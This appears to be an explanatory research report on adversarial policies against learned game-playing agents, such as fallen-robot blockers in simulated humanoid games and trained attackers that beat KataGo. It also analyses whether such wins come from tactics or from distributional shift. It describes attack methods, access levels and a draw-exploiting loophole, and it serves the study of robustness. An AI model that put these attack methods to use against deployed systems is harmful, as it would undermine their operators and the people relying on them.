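# Tactics or distributional shift: how trained adversaries exploit learned agents

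## How an agent is trained to beat a fixed opponent

An adversarial policy is a way of acting that an agent has learned solely to beat one particular opponent. In a simulated game called You Shall Not Pass, one humanoid robot tries to run across a finish line while another tries to stop it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained a blocker that never stands up. It won 86 per cent of its games against a trained runner, compared with 47 per cent for an ordinary blocker.

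There are two ways to explain such a win. The fallen robot may be following a strategy that an observer could recognise and describe, a trap that depends on how the runner reacts. Or it may only be putting the runner into situations that the runner did not meet in training and never learned to handle. The question is which explanation is right, both for robots and for the much stronger Go programs that later lost to the same kind of attack, and how to tell. The answer matters for judging threats, because if unfamiliar situations alone are enough to beat a learned agent, it can be beaten without a clever strategy.

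The agent under attack is the victim, and the agent trained to beat it is the adversary. In this report, an "adversarially trained" agent is one trained to beat a victim. Researchers also use "adversarial training" to mean nearly the opposite, hardening an agent by exposing it to attacks. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) gives formulas for both. In each, the adversary learns to lower the victim's score, but the victim stays fixed in the adversarial-policy version, while in adversarial training it also learns to raise its own score.

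### Freezing the victim

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. In the systems discussed here, a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected total reward.

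A two-player Markov game extends this to two agents in one environment. Gleave and colleagues write it as

$$M = (S, (A_\alpha, A_\nu), T, (R_\alpha, R_\nu)),$$

with $\alpha$ for the adversary and $\nu$ for the victim. $S$ is the set of states, and $A_\alpha$ and $A_\nu$ are the actions open to each player. The transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions. Each player has its own reward function $R$. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss.

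The usual way to train a strong player of such a game is self-play. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines this as training in which an agent plays against copies or past versions of itself, and lists Go, chess, poker and video games among self-play's successes. Self-play provides a steady supply of suitable opponents. An agent that trains against a much weaker player wins every time and learns nothing more, but a recent copy of itself is always about as good as it is. The robot victims were trained by self-play, against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents.

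To build an adversary, the attacker stops the victim's learning and trains only the other side. This changes the mathematical character of the problem. Suppose the adversary lifts an arm. What happens next depends on the simulator's physics and on how the victim moves. While the victim is still learning, its reaction to a lifted arm drifts from week to week. Once its policy is fixed, the reaction becomes one more regularity of the environment, as gravity is, and the adversary can learn it as it learns gravity. Formally, one averages over the victim's possible actions and folds the result into a new transition function:

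$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu).$$

(For robots, whose joints take continuous forces, an integral replaces the sum.) The victim's action $a_\nu$ no longer appears on the left. The same substitution turns the adversary's reward into a function $R'_\alpha$ with the victim's sampled action already filled in. What remains is $(S, A_\alpha, T_\alpha, R'_\alpha)$, a single-agent problem of the ordinary kind. The adversary's objective is

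$$\max_{\pi_\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, R'_\alpha\big(s^{(t)}, a_\alpha^{(t)}, s^{(t+1)}\big)\right],$$

where each action comes from $\pi_\alpha$, each next state comes from $T_\alpha$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, 0.99 in the robot experiments, makes later rewards count slightly less. One refinement: some of the robot victims carry a memory of earlier moments, and for them the reduction is exact only if the state includes the contents of that memory.

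The attacker runs many games and uses a standard learning algorithm to adjust the adversary's weights. Gleave and colleagues gave the adversary a positive reward at the end of a game if it won, a negative one if it lost or drew, and no reward during the game. The objective therefore has no term for standing up, blocking well, or resembling a competent player. Any behaviour that makes this victim lose earns the same reward, whether it is a patient trap or an odd way of lying on the floor, so the training procedure alone doesn't show which of the two the adversary has found.

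Gleave and colleagues argue that freezing the victim is realistic, even if it may seem unfair, because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that further learning cannot introduce new faults. An attacker who can play against the frozen version has as many attempts as the budget allows.

### Best response and exploitability

The best response to a given opponent is the policy that does as well as possible against it. A best response always exists in a two-player zero-sum Markov game of fixed length. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the stronger result that a single policy is the best response from every state and at every step. This policy is also the solution to the adversary's single-agent problem.

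For example, suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Against a victim that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always playing paper earns 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 per round on average. Always playing rock earns 0, and always playing scissors loses 1/4. The best response is therefore to play paper every time. Perfect play means choosing at random with equal odds, and no opponent can expect to average more than 0 against it.

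Exploitability is the gap between those two figures, here 1/4. In general,

$$\text{Expl}(\pi_\nu) = \max_{\pi_\alpha} u_\alpha(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) - v^*,$$

where $u_\alpha$ is the adversary's expected payoff and $v^*$ is what it would get if both sides played perfectly. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, average this gap over the two seats at the table, which has the convenience that the unknown $v^*$ cancels out.

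Playing perfectly and exploiting a weak opponent are different skills. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move with equal odds cannot lose on average to anyone, but Timbers and colleagues point out that it also only ties with a player who always chooses rock. They give another example from Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker, in which a program very close to perfect play won only 30 per cent of what a best response could have won against a weak learned opponent. A victim can therefore have a serious weakness that barely shows against excellent opponents who are not looking for it.

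In a large game nobody can compute the best response. Go has roughly $10^{172}$ possible states. Training an adversary gives an approximation $\hat\pi_\alpha$, and since no policy can outdo the best one,

$$u_\alpha(\hat\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) - v^* \;\le\; \text{Expl}(\pi_\nu).$$

The adversary's result is a lower bound on how exploitable the victim is. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a partly trained adversary that played paper and rock with equal probability would earn 1/8, so the victim must be exploitable by at least that much and perhaps more.

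How loose the bound is depends on the learner. Timbers and colleagues tested theirs on players whose true exploitability they could calculate. Against a player choosing at random in Leduc poker, a neural network recovered about 86 per cent of the true figure. Against a player who always calls in a simplified Texas hold'em, it recovered only 69 per cent, while a method built by hand for poker recovered 99 per cent. In chess, they exploited an early version of a learned program but not later ones. A failed attack of this kind is weak evidence that the victim is sound, because the attacker may never have won a game and so had nothing to learn from, which is what they guessed had happened with the later versions.

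A successful attack, by contrast, proves that the victim and the opponent it trained against were not in a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither side can gain by changing alone. Gleave and colleagues could draw this conclusion about the runner because the fallen blocker raised the blocking side's win rate from 47 to 86 per cent.

Exploitability is a coarse measure. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program that loses to a single ingenious line of play is as exploitable as a program that resigns on the first move, because both can be made to lose every game. They suggest also considering how much training it takes to find the exploit.

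### When beating one opponent does not make a good player

In some games, training against a single opponent would be a perfectly good way to become strong in general. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game transitive if each player $v$ has a rating $f(v)$ and the result of any match is the difference in ratings:

$$\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w).$$

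In such a game, the learner should aim for the same thing against any opponent, because the agent that does best against $w$ has the highest rating and so does best against everyone.

Results are non-transitive when A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. The biased victim above is part of such a cycle. Always-paper beats the victim, the victim beats always-scissors by an average of 1/4 a round, and always-scissors beats always-paper every round. Always-paper is therefore a poor player in general, even though it is a best response to this victim.

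Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game in a broad class is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. For Go or robot wrestling, the useful question is therefore how large the cyclic part is. Self-play relies on that part being small. An agent that beats its latest copy has improved overall only if it still beats the earlier ones, and in a cyclic game it may be repeating a loop of strategies without improving.

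Non-transitivity gives a first test of what an adversary has learned. In You Shall Not Pass, the agent trained to beat the runner did not become an excellent blocker, as it would have if the game were transitive. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked partly for non-transitivity when they attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. If their adversary had won by being better at Go, the result would have been a finding about efficient training, and they would have hesitated to call it an attack. The adversary beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but lost to human amateurs. Such a cycle shows that the adversary exploits something specific to its victim. It does not show whether the cause is tactics or distributional shift, since a trap aimed at one player's habits and a situation outside one player's experience would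 both produce it.

### The older attack: altering what the victim sees

Earlier attacks on learned agents worked by tampering with their input. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, took agents trained on four Atari video games and added small changes to the images that reached the network. Their method asks, for each pixel of the image $x$, in which direction a small change would most reduce the network's preference for the action it currently favours, and then moves every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction:

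$$\eta = \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $y$ is its favoured action and $J$ is the error the attacker tries to increase. In many cases an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more, although the altered image was identical to the original when stored in the usual 8-bit format. In Pong the paddle missed a ball that it would otherwise have hit.

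Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general form. The attacker replaces the true state $s$ with a nearby false one $\bar s$, drawn from a distribution $g(\bar s \mid s)$, and the victim behaves as if its policy were

$$\pi_g(a \mid s) = \sum_{\bar s} g(\bar s \mid s)\, \pi(a \mid \bar s).$$

The state itself and the rules by which it changes stay as they were. Only the victim's picture of the state is false.

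An adversarial policy changes the actual state, using only the moves that any player has, and the victim observes that state accurately. Gleave and colleagues compare the adversary to a pedestrian, who can change what a self-driving car's camera records by stepping off the kerb but cannot repaint individual pixels or make a building vanish. The adversary does not have to be subtle, and can be a robot lying on the ground in plain view.

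The explanation for a victim's failure depends on whether the attacker plays the game. An attacker that only alters the victim's input has no in-game tactics to explain, but one that plays as an opponent could be following a plan.

### How much the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the victim. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes three levels. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system beyond what it returns when queried, a white-box attacker knows everything about it, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. The robot attack was black-box because the adversary could play the victim without limit and watch its actions, but had no access to its weights or internal activity. With only this access, even an attacker who knew the simulator's physics exactly would not know $T_\alpha$, which depends on the victim's policy,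 and would have to learn by playing.

Wang and colleagues had gray-box access to KataGo, meaning they could run its network on any position without reading its weights. This let the adversary use the network to predict KataGo's replies as it searched through possible continuations. The training data included only positions where the adversary was to move, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

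In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained two kinds of adversary in a simulated football game. One kind saw only the pitch, while the other also received the victim's internal activations at every step. The second kind did as well after 5 million steps of training as the first did after 50 million. The victims had only 50 million steps of training, so the tenfold reduction in training may not carry over to very strong victims.

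Casper and colleagues call their attack white-box, but access labels are not used consistently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) classes a view of internal activations as gray-box and reserves "white-box" for full access, including the weights and the ability to retrain the model. It is safer to compare attacks by exactly what the adversary received than by their labels.

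## Distributional shift and tactics defined

Distributional shift is a difference between the situations an agent trained in and those it now meets. For a victim in a game, let $d_{\text{train}}(s)$ be how often it met state $s$ in training, and $d_\alpha(s)$ how often it meets $s$ when it plays against the adversary. Shift occurs whenever the two differ. A state is off-distribution if $d_{\text{train}}(s)$ is zero or close to it, whether or not the victim makes a mistake there.

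Every new opponent changes the mix of states the victim faces a little, so some shift occurs in every game against an adversary, including the games the victim wins. Shift therefore explains a loss only if the victim makes its losing mistakes in off-distribution states, and makes them because it had little or no practice there.

A failure counts as distributional shift only if that kind of position was rare in training. An exact position being new is not enough, because Go has so many positions that most games soon reach one nobody has ever played, and KataGo usually still plays well because the new position resembles others from its training. The classification therefore depends on how finely one sorts positions into kinds.

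A tactic is a sequence of actions that responds to the victim's moves and in which early steps help only if later ones follow. Gleave illustrated the second condition in a podcast interview (Filan, 2020). In a penalty shoot-out between robots, the goalkeeper wins by default if the kicker never gets a shot in, so an adversary in goal only has to make the kicker malfunction. An adversary playing as the kicker would have to make the goalkeeper fall over, then get up itself and score, because the goalkeeper's fall alone would not win the game. Gleave suspected that such an adversary exists but might be much harder to train, because reinforcement learning is generally bad at learning to do one thing and then another.

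The tactical explanation of a win is that the adversary won by using a sequence of this kind. On this explanation, the adversary would stop winning if it could no longer see the victim's moves or had to stop before the last step.

The wording of research papers does not reliably show whether an attack works through tactics or distributional shift. Casper and colleagues use "adversarial" for any policy that is good at making its target fail, which covers both. Although the attacking robot never stands up in two of the games, *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests a plan by describing it as an agent that deceives its victims with "well-designed actions".

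### Three separate questions

The question "tactics or distributional shift?" conflates why the victim errs, how the adversary acts, and how well the adversary plays the game in general.

A victim may err because the situation is unfamiliar, or because it has learned a faulty way of judging familiar situations. Filan, who is not an expert at Go, gave his own play as an example. He has seen plenty of openings, but he errs when a move looks like a standard opening and needs a very different reply, because he treats it as standard. Gleave thought this comparison was a good intuition. He suggested that the victim has a rule of thumb that always worked in training, and that it applies the rule too far when a situation is sufficiently extreme. Both causes contribute in Gleave's account, because the rule is faulty but only an unusual situation exposes the fault.

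One way to separate the causes is to train the victim on the kinds of positions that were unfamiliar to it. If the errors then stop, unfamiliarity caused them. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined versions of KataGo that had trained on many positions containing cyclic groups, which are connected stones that form a loop. In one series of nine rounds, the victim played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary. It learned to beat each of those adversaries, but a newly trained one still beat it with a cyclic group. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the program fails to represent a shape that amateurs easily learn.

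The new groups differed from the old ones in size or in the stones they enclosed, so the victim's losses could still be attributed to unfamiliar, off-distribution positions. But human players found the differences subtle and the defence about equally easy each time. If a victim needs separate practice for each variant, its way of sorting positions is at fault, so this case looks more like faulty judgement than just a gap in experience.

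Separately, an adversary can be open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop agent follows a fixed script, so its action at time $t$ is a function $f(t)$ of time alone. A closed-loop agent chooses each action based on the current state. Here, an adversary counts as closed-loop only if it responds to the victim. A humanoid robot needs constant small corrections to stay balanced, so a kneeling adversary responds to its own body even if it ignores its opponent.

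An adversary can also respond to the victim without using any judgement. Wang and colleagues tested several hand-written opponents against KataGo. One plays Mirror Go, a simple policy that responds to each of KataGo's moves by reflecting it across the board's diagonal.

An adversary's general skill at the game is independent of both tactics and distributional shift. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned the cyclic attack from the game records of the adversary that loses to amateurs, then used it to beat KataGo unaided. The same attack worked for a weak player and a strong one, so an adversary's weakness at ordinary play is not evidence that its winning method lacks a plan.

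The answers combine freely, as these cases show:

| Case | Why the loser errs | How the winner acts | Winner's general skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program scatters stones round the edge of the board and beats KataGo | Probably an unfamiliar kind of game | Ignores almost everything KataGo does | Very low |
| A chess master picks an obscure opening that the opponent has never studied | Unfamiliar positions | Responds to every move | High |
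| A Go player departs slightly from a standard opening against a novice | Faulty judgement of a familiar-looking position | Responds to every move | Usually above the novice's |
| A near-perfect player resigns whenever it recognises one particular opponent | A fault that somebody planted | Need do nothing | May be very low |

The edge-playing program, another of Wang and colleagues' hand-written opponents, won 45 per cent of its games as White when KataGo played without search, choosing moves straight from its network without examining continuations. The program ignores KataGo's play except to pass when a pass would win. Its wins usually came from the bonus points that White receives for moving second, so they are less impressive than they sound. The player that resigns is hypothetical. Gleave described it to show that an optimal policy will lose to a very weak opponent if one adds a device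 that recognises that opponent and resigns.

Shift concerns the victim's states and its experience of them, while a tactic is something the adversary does. An exploit can therefore involve both, as the chess master's opening does.

### Unfamiliar input and input selected to cause an error

A victim that fails on unfamiliar input may fail on most such input, or only on some that the adversary has found. The difference can be enormous, as image classifiers illustrate.

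Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, call the inputs that a classifier gets wrong its error set, $E$. They measure it in two ways. One is the chance that a randomly corrupted image lands in $E$. The other is the distance from a clean image $x_0$ to the nearest point of $E$, which somebody has to search for. If the classifier is linear, with a flat boundary between its two answers, the first quantity fixes the second:

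$$d(x_0, E) = -\sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random noise added to each pixel value, $\mu$ is the error rate under that noise, and $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $\mu$.

With noise of 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, the nearest error lies about 0.23 from the original image, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33. For a small colour image of 3,072 numbers, a typical noisy copy lies at a distance of $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 5.54. The nearest error is therefore more than twenty times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy, even though the classifier gets 99 in 100 of those copies right. Neural networks are not linear, but the ones that Ford and colleagues tested came close to the formula. In the slices of image space they plotted, the error found by search lay in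 the same region as errors produced by random noise and differed from them only in being closer to the original.

The same reasoning applies to a test on the robots in which Gleave and colleagues replaced the adversary with an opponent that moved at random and with one that did not move. The victims had met neither in training. These opponents won between 30 and 50 per cent of penalty shoot-outs, but less than 1 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo wrestling. Gleave and colleagues concluded that most victims cope with off-distribution observations unless somebody has optimised those observations to do harm. In the interview, Gleave said that the attack is "not just seeing something off distribution".

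The test rules out the idea that any odd opponent would win. Distributional shift could still be the explanation, because the adversary may win by producing the small minority of odd inputs that are harmful. A random opponent would seldom produce these, just as random noise seldom produces the nearest input that a classifier gets wrong. Selecting harmful inputs is harder than producing odd ones, but it doesn't require a tactic.

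Some victims lose to opponents whose play is merely unusual. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through its training. Without search, it lost every game to the edge-playing program and every game to one that chose moves uniformly at random. Nobody had selected those moves to exploit a weakness, though both programs did pass when passing would win. Once a hand-written rule stopped KataGo from passing too early, it won every game against both.

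Selected input can also be familiar. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) built a controlled visual task in which they could approximate training on unlimited data, then searched for errors. An unrestricted search found errors almost everywhere, many of them obvious blunders. Restricting the search to the region that genuine examples occupy reduced the number of errors by 90 per cent. The remaining errors tended to lie near the true boundary between classes and looked like the difficult cases that any classifier sometimes gets wrong. On that task, most of the errors that search could find required unfamiliar input, but a minority did not. The proportion could be different in a game, where rules and physics limit which states an adversary can bring about.

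### The training process and the policy it produces

An adversary is not necessarily following a strategy just because it came from a long and successful search for ways to win. The search took place during training, and the resulting policy may be much simpler than the search.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system has been optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. A learning algorithm is an optimiser, because it searches through possible network weights. The network it settles on may or may not be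 an optimiser itself.

During training, an adversary's learning algorithm keeps adjusting to how the victim reacts, but the resulting policy need not adjust in this way. Gleave told Filan that he had some sympathy for the frozen victim, because if somebody could give him amnesia after each game of chess and keep playing him, they would probably find a move to which he reliably replied with something incredibly stupid. Finding that move would take patience and a record of past games, but the opponent would need neither to play it again.

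The robot adversary's designers did not build a search into its network. Hubinger and colleagues accept that a network could learn to run a search of its own, but they hold that whether it does depends on its internal structure, which behaviour alone does not reveal. Neither the robot's habit of lying on the floor nor its success in training therefore shows whether it plans.

The Go adversaries differ in that they search during play. Before each move, the program that beat KataGo examines up to 600 positions, known as visits. Wang and colleagues found that searching more positions did not help and may have hurt. Some search does matter, at least for the later adversary that beat the hardened victim described above. It won 81 per cent of its games with search, and Tseng and colleagues report that it won 13 per cent without.

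### A toy example in two versions

Suppose that a robot victim has never met any of 100 odd postures. Two of them make it fall every time, and each of the other 98 makes it fall 1 per cent of the time. An adversary that picks a posture at random wins with probability

$$\frac{2}{100} \times 1 + \frac{98}{100} \times 0.01 = 0.0298,$$

or about 3 per cent. A trained adversary holds one of the two harmful postures and wins 100 per cent. All the postures are equally unfamiliar, so unfamiliarity alone cannot account for the difference between 3 and 100. Selection accounts for it. The training does not need to be clever, since trying postures at random turns up a harmful one after 50 attempts on average. Nor does the adversary need to watch the victim. If someone records a winning game and replays the adversary's side of it, the replay wins every time as well.

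Ordinary testing could easily miss the harmful postures. A tester who tried 30 of the 100 postures at random would miss both harmful ones with probability $\frac{70}{100} \times \frac{69}{99}$, or about 49 per cent.

Suppose instead that the adversary sets a trap that takes four turns. On each turn, the victim goes left or right with equal probability. The adversary sees the move and must give the matching answer. If it gives one wrong answer, the victim escapes. The victim has met all these positions many times in training. It could avoid the trap, but it wrongly judges the position safe.

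An adversary that responds correctly wins 100 per cent of the time, just as the posture does, so the win rates alone do not tell the two cases apart. The replays do. A recorded win contains four answers that suited the victim's moves in that particular game. In a fresh game, each answer suits the victim's new move with probability one half, and the replay wins with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{16},$$

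or about 6 per cent. A player who guessed each answer would do exactly as well. Everything that made the adversary better than a guesser lay in its responding.

The arithmetic relies on the victim being unpredictable. If the victim made the same four moves in every game, a replay of the adversary's moves would win every time, even if the adversary had been responding to the victim when it first made them. Researchers met this problem in Atari video games. These are deterministic, so an agent can score highly by memorising a fixed sequence of actions, as *First return, then explore* (2020) points out. *Dopamine* (2018) mentions a program called the Brute as an example. The usual remedy comes from *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017). At each step there is a fixed chance, commonly 25 per cent, that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one,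 so a memorised sequence soon stops matching the state of the game.

Many victims would fall in between. Suppose the victim in the trap goes left 90 per cent of the time. Its move on a given turn of the fresh game matches its move in the recording with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, so a replay wins $0.82^4$, or about 45 per cent, of games. A script that always gives the answer to "left" wins $0.9^4$, or about 66 per cent. The best responsive play still wins every game, about 34 percentage points more than the script. A replay's win rate on a real system would likewise depend on the victim's habits as well as the adversary's method.

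Replaying an adversary's recorded actions tests whether its responses to the victim help it win, not whether it responds at all. If the robot in the odd posture turned its head to follow the victim, its actions would depend on the victim's, but a recording would win just as often because the head-turning doesn't help.

The two versions can be combined into a game in which the four correct answers bring the victim face to face with the adversary, which must then adopt one of the harmful postures. An adversary that does both wins every game. One that answers correctly but chooses its posture at random wins about 3 per cent of games, and one that replays old answers and then adopts a harmful posture wins 1 in 16. With replayed answers and a random posture, it wins about 0.2 per cent. The adversary uses a tactic to reach an off-distribution state in which the victim errs, so an explanation that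 left out either the tactic or the distributional shift would be wrong.

### Hard cases

A lookup table can contain every correct reply in the four-turn trap. If the right reply depends on everything the victim has done so far, the table needs 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 entries. It wins every game, while a replay of one of its wins succeeds 1 time in 16. By the definition used here, the table carries out a tactic, because its actions respond to the victim and pay off only at the end. It is not an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because it compares no alternatives, but it puts the victim in the same trouble as a player who works out each reply. Whether the table is pursuing a goal is a separate question, which formal measures of goal-directedness address. In Go, a table of this kind would be impossibly large, so an adversary that replies well across many positions must be using something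 more compact.

Chess beginners often learn a trap called scholar's mate by rote. White brings out the queen and a bishop, both aimed at the pawn on f7 beside Black's king. If Black attacks the queen with a knight, White takes the pawn with the queen and gives checkmate on the fourth move. A child who knows only these four moves is following a script. If Black instead advances a pawn to g6, that pawn attacks the queen and blocks its path to f7, so the script's fourth move is illegal.

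Chess players would call this a trap whoever played it. Under the definition used here, it is a tactic when White watches for the knight move and has a reply ready for the pawn move, and a script when the child plays it without watching Black's moves. The trap's inventor did the responding in advance, by working out what a careless opponent was likely to do. This definition departs from ordinary usage, but it separates what the inventor had to understand from what the child has to do at the board. A novice who falls for the trap may have seen plenty of queens and knights. The mistake is an error of judgement, and it would be hard to call it distributional shift.

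A scarecrow keeps birds off a field by standing still. It does not respond to them and has no later steps to carry out, so it has no tactic, even though the farmer who made it had a purpose and may have tried several designs, much as an adversary tries several postures during training. The bird has seen many people and has good reason to avoid them, so its mistake does not come from unfamiliarity. It applies a sound rule to something that only looks like a person. The scarecrow works without tactics or distributional shift, so ruling out one explanation does not establish the other.

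## Humanoid robots beaten by an opponent on the ground

You Shall Not Pass is one of four simulated games in which Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries. A team at OpenAI had built the games and trained the victims. In every game, a player senses the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, but only the positions of its opponent's joints.

In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker wins unless the runner reaches the finish line. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out in which the goalkeeper loses if it strays from the goal. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids meet in a round arena and the one left standing wins. Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots.

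The OpenAI team had released eleven trained victims: one runner, three kickers, three humanoid wrestlers and four ants. Each had trained for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps. The adversaries trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent as many as any victim.

Each adversary started from random weights, which seems to have mattered. Gleave told Filan that his team also took an ordinary opponent that already won many games and trained it further against the frozen victim, but it did not improve. Small changes to its play no longer helped, although a completely different way of playing would have won far more often. A robot with random weights cannot stand, so it begins its search on the floor, which may partly explain why the winning behaviour looks so odd.

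### How often the adversaries won

For each victim, Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries from different random starts and reported the best one's results over 1,000 games. The best blocker won 86 per cent of its games without touching the runner. In Kick and Defend, the adversary also stayed on the ground, and it beat most kickers more often than ordinary goalkeepers did. Adversaries in Sumo Humans did about as well as an ordinary wrestler, while those in Sumo Ants did poorly.

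Reporting only the best of five runs makes the attack look more effective than it usually is. Wu, Guo and colleagues repeated the attack on the runner from eight random starts in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The average win rate was only slightly above 50 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for the ordinary blocker. They attributed the difference from the earlier result to the choice of starts.

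An attacker who gets only one attempt should care about the average win rate. But studying one adversary that reliably wins 86 per cent of the time is enough to explain how it wins. The tests below mostly used the best adversaries, and less successful ones may work differently.

### Strange opponents that lose

The random and motionless opponents won 30 to 50 per cent of penalty shoot-outs but almost never won in You Shall Not Pass or sumo. Gleave and colleagues treat these results as a single test of distributional shift, but the games have different rules, so their results show different things.

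The result is clearest in You Shall Not Pass. A blocker that cannot stand up has little chance of physically stopping the runner, so it wins only if the runner fails by itself. Gleave told Filan that the random opponent looks quite similar to the adversary. The runner still gets past the random opponent in more than 99 games out of 100, so seeing a robot thrash about on the ground is not enough to make the runner fall.

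In Sumo Humans, the low win rate is much weaker evidence that an opponent moving at random or going limp fails to confuse the victim. Such an opponent soon falls over, and the wrestler that falls first loses, even if its fall confuses the victim.

The shoot-out has the opposite problem, because a goalkeeper that does nothing wins every time the kicker misses. Testing whether strange goalkeepers confuse the kickers therefore requires knowing how often the kickers would miss anyway.

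According to Gleave, the OpenAI team had also pushed one of the victim robots with random forces and found it quite robust.

A later internship project at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley tried the simplest kind of adversary, one that outputs the same action at every step. *Defending against adversarial policies in reinforcement* reports that a random search for such a policy did no better than the project's own learning algorithm, which did worse than the original attack. This is only weak evidence that the adversary has to do something more complicated, because the search may have been too short and constant motor commands do not make a humanoid hold a chosen pose.

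### Blindfolding the victim

Gleave and colleagues then hid the opponent from the victim. They left the victim's network unchanged but fixed the opponent's position in its input at a typical value from the start of a game. The masked runner won 99 per cent of its games against the fallen adversary. Against an ordinary blocker, it lost 78 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for the unmasked runner.

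These results form a loop. The fallen adversary beats the sighted runner, the sighted runner narrowly beats the ordinary blocker, the ordinary blocker beats the masked runner, and the masked runner beats the fallen adversary. The runner therefore does much worse against the fallen adversary when it can see its opponent. Gleave and colleagues point out that an ideal reasoner never expects to do worse with more information, since it can ignore what it does not need.

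In the test, a runner that cannot see the adversary runs past it, so the adversary must win through what the runner observes rather than by getting in the way. But a tactic can also work through observation. A footballer's feint fails against a defender who is looking elsewhere, so masking would defeat a feint just as it defeats a harmful posture.

Masking also gives a little evidence about unfamiliarity. Ordinary opponents do not stay at their starting positions for a whole game, so the constant input is itself unlike what the runner saw in training. Yet the runner copes almost perfectly as long as nobody is really blocking its path.

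In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (2021), Guo, Wu and colleagues repeated the test by setting the victim's view of its opponent to zero. They used adversaries trained by Gleave's method and by their own new method, and added StarCraft II, a strategy video game. The figures are the percentages of games that the victim won or drew.

| Game | Gleave's method, victim sighted | Gleave's method, victim blinded | Guo's method, victim sighted | Guo's method, victim blinded |
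|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 45 | 97 | 14 | 94 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48 | 97 | 26 | 98 |
| Sumo Humans | 65 | 68 | 53 | 67 |
| Sumo Ants | 91 | 95 | 86 | 87 |
| StarCraft II | 64 | 98 | 2 | 24 |

The first row helps explain the penalty results. A blinded kicker avoided defeat in 94 to 97 per cent of shoot-outs against a goalkeeper on the ground, so a kicker seldom misses when it sees nothing unusual. If the kickers in the two studies were similar, confusion probably accounts for much of the 30 to 50 per cent that random and motionless goalkeepers won. Unfamiliarity alone seems to make the kickers much worse, though it barely affects the runner.

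The StarCraft figures are harder to interpret. Guo's adversary still won most of its games when the victim could not see it. The adversary may have learned to play well in the ordinary sense, or a StarCraft agent that cannot see its opponent may be unable to defend itself against anyone.

### Winning without a mistake by the victim

In Sumo Ants, blinding the victim made almost no difference to Guo's adversary, which exploited a loophole by jumping off the arena onto the ground. Under the OpenAI team's rules, a game is a draw if a player falls without having touched its opponent, so the jump denied the victim a win. The adversary avoided defeat in about 88 per cent of games and the victim in 86 per cent. If those figures describe comparable games, roughly three-quarters were draws.

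Guo's training method explains why the adversary looked for draws. Gleave's method penalised the adversary for draws as well as losses. Guo and colleagues trained theirs to widen the gap between the two players' expected rewards:

$$\max_\theta \big(V^\alpha_{\pi_\theta}(s) - V^\nu_{\pi_\theta}(s)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adversary's weights, and $V^\alpha$ and $V^\nu$ are the total rewards the adversary and the victim can expect from state $s$ onwards. An outcome that is bad for the adversary can still raise this objective if it also hurts the victim. In a strictly zero-sum game, $V^\nu = -V^\alpha$, so the gap is $2V^\alpha$ and the new objective is equivalent to the old one, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

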